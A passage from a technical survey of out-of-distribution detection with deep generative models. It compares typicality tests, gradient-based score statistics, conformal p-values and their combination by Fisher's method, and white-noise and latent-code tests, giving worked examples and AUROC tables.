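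The typicality score corrects most of the reversal on CIFAR-10 → SVHN but usually does slightly worse than the likelihood where the likelihood already works. When outliers have low likelihoods, a two-sided rule catches fewer of them than a one-sided rule with the same false-alarm rate, because some of its false alarms are inliers with high likelihoods. In Morningstar and colleagues' 28 tests with models trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, typicality beat the likelihood only twice and did worse 16 times. But it never lost more than 0.07 and gained 0.81 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of outlier to expect.

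Single images are hard to detect because the likelihoods of real photographs vary so much that the thin shell of the Gaussian example has no close counterpart. The standard Gaussian's log-density has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats in 3,072 dimensions, while the figure for Glow on CIFAR-10 is probably over 1,000 nats. The average gap for SVHN was about 2,100 nats in Nalisnick and colleagues' earlier measurements, but the test still missed more than half of SVHN pairs.

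As a result, the test flags unusual inliers. Bomatter and colleagues looked at the images with the highest typicality scores in a test with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the outliers. They found CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, whose likelihoods were even higher than those of the SVHN house numbers. Morningstar and colleagues saw false alarms on images with plain backgrounds, which have the highest likelihoods, and on images with noisy backgrounds, which have the lowest.

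The spread also explains how the score can fall below chance. Bomatter and colleagues attribute the AUROC of 0.421 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA to face likelihoods that overlap with those of CIFAR-10 but are more concentrated, so the faces often lie closer to the average than the inliers do. The shifted Gaussian above has the same problem and would give an AUROC of about 0.37. On CelebA → CIFAR-10, the spread may help. Glow's 0.634 would be expected if the two averages coincided and the CIFAR-10 log-likelihoods were about 1.5 times as spread out as those of the faces. In that case, larger batches would not raise the score, because averaging shrinks both spreads by the same factor.

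A better density model doesn't necessarily improve the score. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.74 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN for two diffusion models that build images from coarse to fine. These models fit CIFAR-10 better than Glow does, at about 2.35 bits per dimension compared with 3.35, yet Morningstar and colleagues' Glow reached an AUROC of 0.870.

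Researchers still use the single-input score as a baseline. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies it to recordings of brain activity, but computes $\hat H$ on held-out data, which avoids the shift caused by overfitting. Earlier experiments had found that this change made a negligible difference.

### Distance from the annulus

A flow also allows a more direct test of typicality. The latent codes of typical images should lie near the Gaussian annulus, so the distance from a sphere of radius $\sqrt{3072}$ can serve as the outlier score. Choi and colleagues used this score as a baseline for WAIC. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.744 on SVHN but only 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on ImageNet32, where the plain likelihood did much better.

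These scores are probably so far below chance because Glow places the CIFAR-10 codes inside the theoretical sphere. Outliers whose codes lie nearer to the sphere look more typical than the inliers. Measuring the distance from the average radius of the training codes might avoid this, much as the typicality test uses the average training likelihood instead of the model's entropy.

Nalisnick and colleagues kept the theoretical radius but applied the test to batches and used a bootstrap threshold. The table shows the share of batches of ten that each method flagged when using Glow.

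| Test | Typicality test | Distance from the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 100% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet → SVHN | 100% | 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST → notMNIST | 69% | 100% |

The distance did well on ImageNet here but failed on it in Choi and colleagues' experiment, so the result seems to depend on where a particular network places its codes. It flagged no batches of MNIST digits at any batch size, although it mistakenly flagged 1% to 3% of clothing batches. The digits' codes were presumably closer to the sphere than the clothing's. The SVHN results were weak because the distance ignores the log-determinant, which was the source of SVHN's excess likelihood in Nalisnick and colleagues' earlier Glow.

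## How can several tests be merged into one p-value?

The typicality test uses only the likelihood, so it misses outliers whose likelihood is close to the training average. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) add a second test that uses the gradient of the log-likelihood. They convert each result into a p-value, the probability that an inlier would look at least as unusual as the new input. They merge the two p-values with a formula Ronald Fisher published in 1925. The method works with any generative model that has a differentiable likelihood and needs no second model.

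### The score statistic

Statisticians call the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters the "score", which is unrelated to the term "outlier score". For one input, this gradient is the direction in which a training step would move the parameters to make that input more likely. Once training has converged, the gradients of the training images average out to about zero, but each single image still has its own. Rao's score statistic measures how large the gradient is compared with its usual variation:

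$$S(x) = \nabla \ell(\theta_0)^\top I(\theta_0)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_0), \qquad I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)^\top\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the new input, $\theta_0$ is the vector of trained parameters and $I$ is the Fisher information matrix. A high value marks an outlier. The related likelihood-ratio, Wald and gradient tests would require refitting the model to the new input. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate the Wald and gradient tests with a few optimisation steps, but the updates were unstable.

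The exact score statistic is out of reach for a neural network. With a million parameters, the Fisher matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, and it may have no inverse, because many parameter settings can describe the same distribution. Bergamin and colleagues therefore keep only its diagonal and estimate that from the $T$ training inputs:

$$S(x) \approx \sum_j \frac{g_j(x)^2}{D_j + \epsilon}, \qquad D_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T g_j(x_t)^2$$

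where $g_j$ is the derivative with respect to parameter $j$, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. One pass through the training set yields every $D_j$ as well as the average log-likelihood for the typicality test. After that, each new input costs one gradient computation.

In a made-up example, a model has two parameters whose squared derivatives average 100 and 0.01 on the training data. An inlier with derivatives 12 and 0.1 has a score statistic of $1.44 + 1 = 2.44$, and an outlier with derivatives 10 and 0.5 has $1 + 25 = 26$. The plain gradient norm wrongly ranks the inlier as more unusual, because it depends almost entirely on the first parameter, while the outlier's derivative is unusual only for the second.

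The diagonal approximation ignores any correlation between derivatives. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found that the Fisher matrices of such models have large diagonal values. This gives the approximation some support, but the off-diagonal entries are far more numerous and could still matter in total. Bergamin and colleagues suspect the approximation is poor for larger networks, since their score statistic did worse on colour photographs.

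### Two cases where one test fails

Bergamin and colleagues use a $d$-dimensional Gaussian model to explain why the tests complement each other. The model has identity covariance and the correct mean, zero. For $n$ inputs, the score statistic is $\|x_1 + \dots + x_n\|^2$, up to a constant factor. The typicality statistic is half the gap between the inputs' average squared length and $d$.

The score statistic takes its lowest possible value, zero, at the origin, so a single point there seems to fit the model perfectly. The typicality test easily flags that point as an outlier, because the origin is far from the Gaussian annulus.

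The typicality test fails on two samples from a truncated normal distribution, a standard Gaussian restricted to vectors with all-positive coordinates. The restriction changes the signs of the coordinates but not their squares, so the vectors' lengths have the same distribution as those of inliers. But two all-positive vectors point in similar directions, which makes their sum longer. The sum's squared length averages $2d(1 + 2/\pi) \approx 10{,}055$, compared with 6,144 for two inliers, with a standard deviation of about 157 for the inliers. The score statistic therefore separates the pairs almost perfectly.

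This second case needs at least two inputs. For one input, the score statistic is $\|x\|^2$, which in this model is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. It therefore provides no information beyond the likelihood, and neither test can detect a single truncated sample. The argument for combining the tests on single images thus rests on experiments with neural networks, whose gradients can contain information that the likelihood lacks.

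### Turning a statistic into a p-value

The two statistics have different scales and distributions, so adding them directly would make little sense. Held-out inliers solve this problem. In the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse, the p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{held-out inliers with a statistic at least as high as } x\text{'s}\}}{n + 1}$$

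where $n$ is the number of held-out inliers. Suppose that $n = 2{,}999$ and that 119 held-out inliers have a typicality gap at least as large as the new input's. Its p-value for typicality is $120/3{,}000 = 0.04$. If 299 of them have a score statistic at least as high, the other p-value is 0.10. For batches, Bergamin and colleagues compute the statistics on many bootstrapped batches of the same size instead.

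Flagging inputs with $p \le \alpha$ wrongly flags at most a share $\alpha$ of inliers, on average over possible held-out sets. For a particular held-out set, the share can be higher. With 3,000 held-out inliers and $\alpha = 1\%$, the distribution that Bates and colleagues give for the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.18 percentage points, so a rate of 1.3% would not be surprising. They also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, but these make the test less sensitive. With 1,000 held-out inliers, one such adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

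### Fisher's method

Fisher's method merges $k$ p-values into one statistic:

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^k \ln p_j$$

For an inlier, each p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $-2\ln p_j$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the $k$ tests are also independent, the sum of these terms has a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, and its upper tail gives the combined p-value. For two tests, the combined p-value is $P(1 - \ln P)$, where $P = p_1 p_2$.

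The p-values 0.04 and 0.10 from above give $X^2 = -2(\ln 0.04 + \ln 0.10) \approx 11.04$. With four degrees of freedom, the combined p-value is $0.004 \times (1 + 5.52) \approx 0.026$, lower than either original, because two moderately unusual results are stronger evidence together than separately. But an uninformative test can weaken the evidence from an informative one. With p-values of 0.04 and 0.80, the combined value is 0.14, so a detector with a 5% threshold would miss an input that the first test alone would flag.

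### When the tests are correlated

Fisher's method counts correlated evidence more than once. In the extreme case, if someone runs the same test twice and gets a p-value of 0.04 both times, the combined p-value is 0.012, although the second run added no information. A nominal 5% threshold would flag every input whose single p-value is below 0.093, so the real false-alarm rate would be 9.3%.

Bergamin and colleagues checked for this problem with a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST. The correlation between the two statistics on held-out images was −0.014, and the combined values for inliers followed the expected chi-squared curve. The chi-squared fit is the stronger evidence, because uncorrelated statistics can still be dependent. In the Gaussian model with one input, both statistics depend only on the length of $x$. Their correlation is still close to zero, because the typicality gap grows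 in both directions from the average. Fisher's method would have a false-alarm rate of about 7% there at a nominal 5%. The good fit for this PixelCNN++ may not hold for Glow or a VAE.

The harmonic mean of the p-values is an alternative when the tests are dependent. Wilson (2019) developed it in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* for studies that test millions of genetic variants. For two equally weighted tests, it is $2p_1p_2/(p_1 + p_2)$.

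| The two p-values | Fisher's method | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| 0.04 and 0.80 | 0.142 | 0.076 |

Repeating a test leaves the harmonic mean unchanged. The smaller p-value dominates the mean, so an uninformative test weakens the result less. However, two moderately low p-values do not reinforce each other.

However, the harmonic mean isn't quite a valid p-value. Wilson describes it as slightly too lenient and provides corrected thresholds. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is too lenient at every significance level, even for independent tests. With two independent tests, a nominal 5% threshold gives only about 5.5% false alarms. Vovk and Wang derived a multiplier, reproduced in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023), that makes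 the harmonic mean valid under any dependence. For two tests the multiplier is 2, and the result is never lower than the Bonferroni correction, which is twice the smaller p-value. So the harmonic mean has no advantage over Bonferroni for two tests if nothing is known about their dependence.

Because p-values for the same input are often correlated, another option is to keep Fisher's statistic but correct its distribution. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) does this for 14 outlier scores computed from classifiers, using Brown's correction, which rescales Fisher's statistic to fit a chi-squared distribution. The correction changes the false-alarm rate but not the order of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

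*Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that Fisher's method with dependent tests typically requires either their joint distribution under the null hypothesis or computationally intensive resampling. Outlier detection is easier because held-out inliers provide samples from that joint distribution. One can compute $X^2$ for a second set of held-out inliers, then use the p-value formula above to rank the new input's $X^2$ among theirs. This works regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

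Dependence also causes trouble when Fisher's method is used to pool the p-values of many inputs. Even if the inputs are independent, their p-values are not, because they all rely on the same held-out set. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test inputs as held-out inliers, a nominal 5% test for any outliers in the collection gives a false alarm about 20% of the time. Bergamin and colleagues avoid this in their batch tests by computing each statistic for the whole batch first.

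### How well does the combination work?

Bergamin and colleagues tested five models on each dataset pair, including a hierarchical VAE with three layers of codes. They also gave the same two statistics to the density of states estimator (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2020. DoSE fits a smooth density to each statistic's values on inliers, then adds up the log-densities of a new input's values. A low total means that the values are rare among inliers, which marks an outlier. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

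| Model | Gradient norm | Typicality | Score statistic | Both, Fisher's method | Both, DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST → MNIST** | | | | | |
| PixelCNN++ (dropout) | 0.871 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| PixelCNN++ (no dropout) | 0.953 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.890 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| Glow (Adam) | 0.771 | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
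| Hierarchical VAE | 0.871 | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.950 |
| **CIFAR-10 → SVHN** | | | | | |
| PixelCNN++ (first) | 0.801 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| PixelCNN++ (second) | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Glow (Adam) | 0.784 | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |

Fisher's method beats both of its component tests in three of five models on each dataset pair. It never does worse than the weaker component, so it protects against a bad choice of test. The two failures on Fashion-MNIST, Glow (RMSProp) and the hierarchical VAE, show the dilution problem. Typicality performs at chance for both models, so combining it with the score statistic gives worse results than the score statistic alone.

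The harmonic mean suffers less from this dilution. It reached 0.885 with Glow (RMSProp) on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, where Fisher's method reached 0.860, but it did worse than Fisher's method with both PixelCNN++ models on each pair. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) reduces dilution with a likelihood-ratio rule that gives strong weight to clearly unusual results and almost none to ordinary ones, so a normal result on one test hardly offsets an unusual one on another. The rule outperformed Fisher's method in the paper's experiments, but these used networks trained to recognise altered versions of the same image, not generative models.

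For both PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient norm alone scores much higher than the combination (0.801 against 0.683 for one of them). Bergamin and colleagues still prefer the score statistic, because the gradient norm can fall far below chance when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets are swapped.

Most of the gains on CIFAR-10 → SVHN are small compared with the variation between training runs. Two checkpoints of Glow (RMSProp) with the same held-out likelihood gave combined AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.828. Typicality alone reached 0.853 at the second checkpoint, so the combination no longer helped. For the hierarchical VAE, the combination does slightly worse than typicality in the table, but over five retrained networks it averaged 0.884 against typicality's 0.871. The score statistic caused most of the variation across these networks, with a standard deviation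 of 0.026 compared with 0.003 for typicality.

The hierarchical VAE's figures for Fashion-MNIST are also uncertain, because the main table lists 0.488 for typicality and an appendix table lists 0.834. The average over five retrained networks was 0.506, which supports the main table.

Fisher's method beats DoSE with the same statistics in eight of the ten rows. Bergamin and colleagues attribute this to DoSE ignoring useful prior knowledge that outliers should have high values of both statistics. DoSE treats any rare value as a sign of an outlier, including a low one. This can also be an advantage. For example, DoSE could detect the point at the origin from its extraordinarily low score statistic, which a one-sided p-value cannot do.

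The comparison is mixed when DoSE uses the statistics that Morningstar and colleagues chose for each kind of model. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood and its two terms, the latent log-density and the log-determinant. With Glow (Adam), DoSE then scored 0.957 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, against the combination's 0.884, but 0.782 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, against the combination's 0.861.

Batches of two help, as they did for typicality alone. The combination's result rose from 0.937 to 0.993 for PixelCNN++ (dropout) on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, and from 0.683 to 0.780 for the first PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, the result for single images was between 0.55 and 0.59 for all five models.

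### Controlling false discoveries

A p-value gives a natural threshold for one input, but the threshold can mislead when someone searches a large dataset for outliers. In a dataset with 10,000 inliers and 100 outliers, flagging everything with $p \le 0.05$ flags about 500 inliers. Even if it also catches every outlier, about five out of six flagged inputs are false alarms.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of inliers among the flagged inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $\alpha$:

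1. Sort the p-values of all $N$ inputs from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $i\alpha/N$.
3. Flag the inputs with the $i$ lowest p-values.

For example, suppose ten inputs have p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035, 0.06, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.1. The fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.04, and every later one is above its limit, so the procedure flags the first four inputs.

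Bates and colleagues prove that this works for p-values computed from a shared set of held-out inliers, even though sharing the set makes the p-values dependent. If a fraction $\pi_0$ of the inputs are inliers, the false discovery rate is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, averaged over possible held-out sets. Bergamin and colleagues take their combined p-values from the chi-squared distribution, so their guarantee also holds only if the two tests are independent. Ranking $X^2$ among its values on a second set of held-out inliers would remove that requirement.

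The guarantee limits the share of flagged inputs that are inliers, not the share of inliers that are flagged. Bergamin and colleagues blur the two when they describe it as a limit on the rate at which inliers are classified as outliers. Their plots show that the share of inliers flagged stays below $\alpha$, which is weaker evidence for the guarantee. In the dataset of 10,100 inputs, flagging 4% of the 10,000 inliers and all 100 outliers would keep that share under 5%, yet 80% of the flagged inputs would be inliers.

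Neither rate limits the number of missed outliers. A procedure that flags nothing has a false discovery rate of zero but misses every outlier. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, at every $\alpha$ below 0.2, the procedure flagged only five images, all of them inliers, so it missed every outlier.

Those five may be an artefact of how Bergamin and colleagues compute p-values. Their formula lacks the added 1, so an image more extreme than every held-out inlier gets a p-value of exactly zero, and the procedure flags it at any $\alpha$. With 3,000 held-out images and 7,000 test inliers, this should happen to about 2.3 inliers per statistic, or nearly five for the two together. The added 1 prevents such errors but makes it harder to flag inputs at small $\alpha$. With 3,000 held-out inliers, no p-value can be below 1/3,001, so if 10,000 inputs are tested at $\alpha = 0.05$, the procedure flags either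 at least 67 of them or none.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a similar procedure to several statistics of one input and guarantee its false-alarm rate however those statistics depend on each other. They point out that the detection rate can't be similarly guaranteed without prior knowledge of the outliers. In their example, a detector adds two independent standard normal statistics and flags high totals. If outliers raise one statistic by 1 and lower the other by 1, the total has the same distribution as for inliers, so the detector flags outliers and inliers at the same rate.

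## Which other measurements of a model reveal outliers?

Researchers have built outlier scores from several measurements other than an image's likelihood: the gradient at each layer, the prediction error at each pixel, the latent code from a flow, and the cleaned-up versions of noisy copies that a diffusion model produces. Several of these scores detect outliers that the typicality test misses. However, a linear model can match one of the newest methods on the standard image pairs, so the gains don't always come from the deep network.

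### Gradients, layer by layer

Bergamin and colleagues' score statistic reduces a whole network's gradient to one number. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* keeps one number per layer because gradient sizes differ between layers by orders of magnitude. A plain gradient norm therefore mostly reflects the layers with the largest gradients. The score statistic rescales the derivatives, but the small constant that prevents division by zero can still make the contribution of layers with tiny gradients negligible.

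The paper also gives a reason to prefer gradients to likelihoods, which is that a density depends on the format of the data. Suppose an invertible map $T$ converts an image $x$ from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. Then

$$\log p_T(T(x)) = \log p(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|$$

For 20 CIFAR-10 images, this conversion changed the log-density by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow is about 1.07, so a change of colour format could affect whether some images look like outliers. The last term doesn't contain the model's parameters, so the gradient with respect to them is the same in both formats.

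The score takes four steps to compute:

1. Compute the log-likelihood of the input and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
2. For each layer $j$, add up the squared derivatives to get $f_j(x) = \|\nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(x)\|^2$.
3. Standardise $\log f_j(x)$ with the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ that held-out inliers have in that layer.
4. Square the standardised values and add them up:

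$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\frac{\log f_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2 + \text{const}$$

This score is the negative log-density under one independent Gaussian per layer, so a high value marks an outlier. Unusually small gradients raise the score as much as unusually large ones.

The use of Gaussians is based on a chi-squared approximation. After training, each derivative averages about zero over the inliers. If the $k$ derivatives in a layer are uncorrelated, equally variable and roughly Gaussian, the sum of their squares is proportional to a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom, and its logarithm is close to Gaussian when $k$ is large. To support the assumption of weak correlation, the paper sampled parts of the Fisher matrix and found that the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others.

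Taken literally, the theory also determines the spread of $\log f_j$, giving a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2/10{,}000} \approx 0.014$ for a layer with 10,000 parameters. The method instead estimates the mean and spread from held-out inliers, so it relies only on the Gaussian shape, which fitted the observed values well.

Combining layers helps most when they provide separate evidence. Suppose that outliers shift $\log f_j$ by half a standard deviation in each of Glow's 1,353 layers, too little to notice in any single layer. The average score then rises by about 6.5 of its own standard deviations if the layers are independent, but by only 0.18 if they are perfectly correlated. Real networks fall between these extremes, because the measured correlations were strong between neighbouring layers but faded quickly with distance. Adding up Gaussian log-densities worked slightly better than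 Fisher's method on every dataset, possibly because correlation between neighbouring layers affects it less.

The paper compared the score with the typicality test on all 20 ordered pairs of five datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table gives AUROCs with Glow for six of the pairs.

| Test | Typicality, one image | Layer gradients, one image | Typicality, batch of five | Layer gradients, batch of five |
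|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.953 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.997 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GTSRB → SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.612 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet32 → CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.851 |

On single images, the gradients did better on 17 of the 20 pairs and raised the average AUROC from 0.726 to 0.852. On batches of five CelebA outliers, the typicality test stayed below chance because the average likelihoods are too similar, while the gradients did much better than on single images. So the gradients contain information that the likelihood lacks, even if a single image gives too little of it.

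The advantage was much less consistent with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the AUROC for single images was 0.557 with layer gradients and 0.901 with typicality, although the gradients still had the higher average over all pairs. The paper suggests this may be because the diffusion model has fewer layers (276). Another possible cause is that these tests used only the last denoising step's log-likelihood, because computing the full bound took about a minute per image. Both methods did badly with a VAE that generated poor images. The paper does not compare its score with Bergamin and colleagues' statistic or claim an advantage over it.

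### Correlation left in the prediction errors

An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. If it predicts inliers well, its errors on them should look like white noise, meaning they average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. On an unfamiliar image, the model may miss some of the structure, which leaves its errors correlated. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* uses this correlation as an outlier score.

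The test first divides each error by its usual size on inliers, which gives a sequence $R_1, \dots, R_d$. It then computes the Box–Pierce statistic from time-series analysis:

$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}, \qquad \hat\rho_l = \frac{1}{d-l}\sum_{t=1}^{d-l} R_t R_{t+l}$$

Here $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ places apart. For independent Gaussian errors, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $L$ degrees of freedom, so each lag adds about 1 to $Q$. With 3,072 pixel values, even a small correlation of 0.1 at a single lag adds about 31.

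This test easily detects the sequence alternating between two numbers that the typicality test misses. Values two places apart are identical, so the lag-2 term alone adds about 3,072 to $Q$.

For images, the test uses only lags that compare a pixel with those directly above or below it. In a 32 × 32 colour image, these lags are multiples of 96. Most other lags compare unrelated positions, which adds noise to the score for both inliers and outliers.

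The paper argues that the test should be less sensitive to modelling errors than the likelihood, because it needs only the average prediction for each pixel value instead of the full distribution. A linear predictor is therefore enough. Fitting one amounts to modelling the images as a single multivariate Gaussian with the training set's covariance.

That linear version beat the one using deep autoregressive networks on five of six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 inliers with CelebA outliers, where the deep version reached an AUROC of 0.97 and the linear one 0.67. The deep version did worst with TinyImageNet inliers and SVHN outliers, where its AUROC was 0.62 and the linear version's was 0.99. A plausible reason is that deep networks learn local patterns common to most images, so they also predict the outliers well and leave little correlation for the test to detect.

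The linear model's likelihood failed just as deep models' likelihoods do. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 → SVHN was 0.02, an almost completely reversed ranking. Another score from the same Gaussian ranked the images nearly correctly, with an AUROC of 0.95. This supports the view that a model can be useful for detection even when its likelihood ranks outliers badly. It also shows that these outliers can be detected without knowing what the images depict.

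### Latent codes that should look like noise

*Further Analysis* tests only for correlation because it considers full independence too strict a requirement for an imperfect model. Bomatter and colleagues do require it, using a newer kind of flow. Their method, Signal in the Noise, converts the image to its latent code, which for an inlier should look like 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A single code is thus a large sample, so classical goodness-of-fit tests can check it without a batch of images.

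The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the values in the code have the right distribution, whatever their order. With the values sorted from lowest to highest as $Z_{(1)}, \dots, Z_{(D)}$, it is

$$S_{\text{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(Z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1 - \Phi(Z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The statistic averages 1 for true Gaussian noise and grows if the mean, the variance or the shape is wrong. It easily detects the vector with all-positive coordinates that defeated both of Bergamin and colleagues' tests when it came alone. For such a vector in 3,072 dimensions, the statistic would be around 1,190.

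To check for dependence, Bomatter and colleagues compute the power spectrum of the code, which measures how strongly each frequency is present. In white noise, the power varies from one frequency to another with a standard deviation equal to its mean. The test statistic is the ratio of the two:

$$S_{\text{CV}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{PSD}}}{\mu_{\text{PSD}}}$$

The ratio is close to 1 for noise and higher if a pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies. Multiplying the whole code by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so only the Anderson–Darling statistic can detect codes that are noise-like but too large or too small.

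The outlier score is the higher of the two statistics' percentiles among held-out inliers. An image at the 60th percentile on one test and the 99th on the other scores 0.99. Unlike in Fisher's method, the ordinary result doesn't weaken the unusual one. In an ablation, replacing the maximum with DoSE's sum of smoothed log-densities lowered the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.915 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. The maximum only makes sense for statistics that are high for outliers, so it can't simply replace the sum in DoSE, where either a high or a low likelihood may indicate an outlier.

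Taking the maximum raises the false-positive rate. If the two statistics are independent, 9.75% of inliers are above the 95th percentile on at least one of them. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the held-out inliers in two. They use one half to compute the percentiles and the other to estimate the distribution of the maximum, from which they set the threshold. This works even if the statistics are strongly dependent, and the measured false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 closely matched the chosen ones.

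The formal guarantee is much looser than those measurements. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ held-out images, the false-positive rate is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{4\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 5,000 images, the size of their CIFAR-10 validation set, a nominal rate of 5% guarantees only that the actual rate stays below about 20%. Ranking the score among those of the second half, using the p-value formula that Bates and colleagues analyse, would keep the actual rate at or below 5% on average over held-out sets.

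There is no comparable guarantee for detecting outliers. Bomatter and colleagues argue that an invertible flow preserves probability, so images that are very improbable under the model must map to regions where Gaussian noise rarely falls. But a region with a tiny probability can still consist of codes that look like ordinary noise, so experiments are needed to determine whether the two statistics are unusual for real outliers.

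The table compares the method with two likelihood-based scores from the same flows, and with the published results for the white-noise tests.

| AUROC | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise | White-noise test, PixelCNN++ | White-noise test, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
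| CelebA → SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Signal in the Noise clearly beats typicality and DoSE on all four pairs. But the linear white-noise test from 2020, which uses no neural network, matches it to within about 0.01 on every pair. Bomatter and colleagues didn't include that test among their baselines. The two papers may have prepared their images differently, and the close agreement could be partly luck. Still, the agreement suggests that the flow's codes reveal mostly the same differences in pixel correlation that a linear model can find.

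Bomatter and colleagues also tested their method on 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. Its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. It was especially good at detecting JPEG compression (0.97, against 0.65 for DoSE) and pixelation (0.95, against 0.59). It was weakest on reduced contrast, where its AUROC of 0.60 was below DoSE's 0.70. On added Gaussian noise it reached 0.91, while the plain likelihood had a perfect AUROC.

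The Anderson–Darling test was better at detecting changes in brightness, while the power spectrum was better at detecting motion blur and pixelation. This is because codes with a high Anderson–Darling score contained large flat patches left over from plain backgrounds, and those with a high power-spectrum score contained checkerboard patterns.

Some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs leave the same flat patches, so the method can wrongly flag them. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network architecture causes these patches. Calibrating on inliers keeps such errors within the chosen false-positive rate, but it raises the threshold, which makes real outliers easier to miss. The method takes little compute because it uses the code but not the likelihood.

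### Statistics from a diffusion model's path

Diffusion models offer many measurements because they process an image at a series of noise levels. DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh proposed in 2024, follows the path between an image and pure noise and measures how fast the path changes and how sharply it curves. The diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on the inliers, so one model can be used for many inlier datasets. DiffPath relies on the model turning even outliers into something close to ordinary noise, whereas Signal in the Noise relies on a flow failing to do so.

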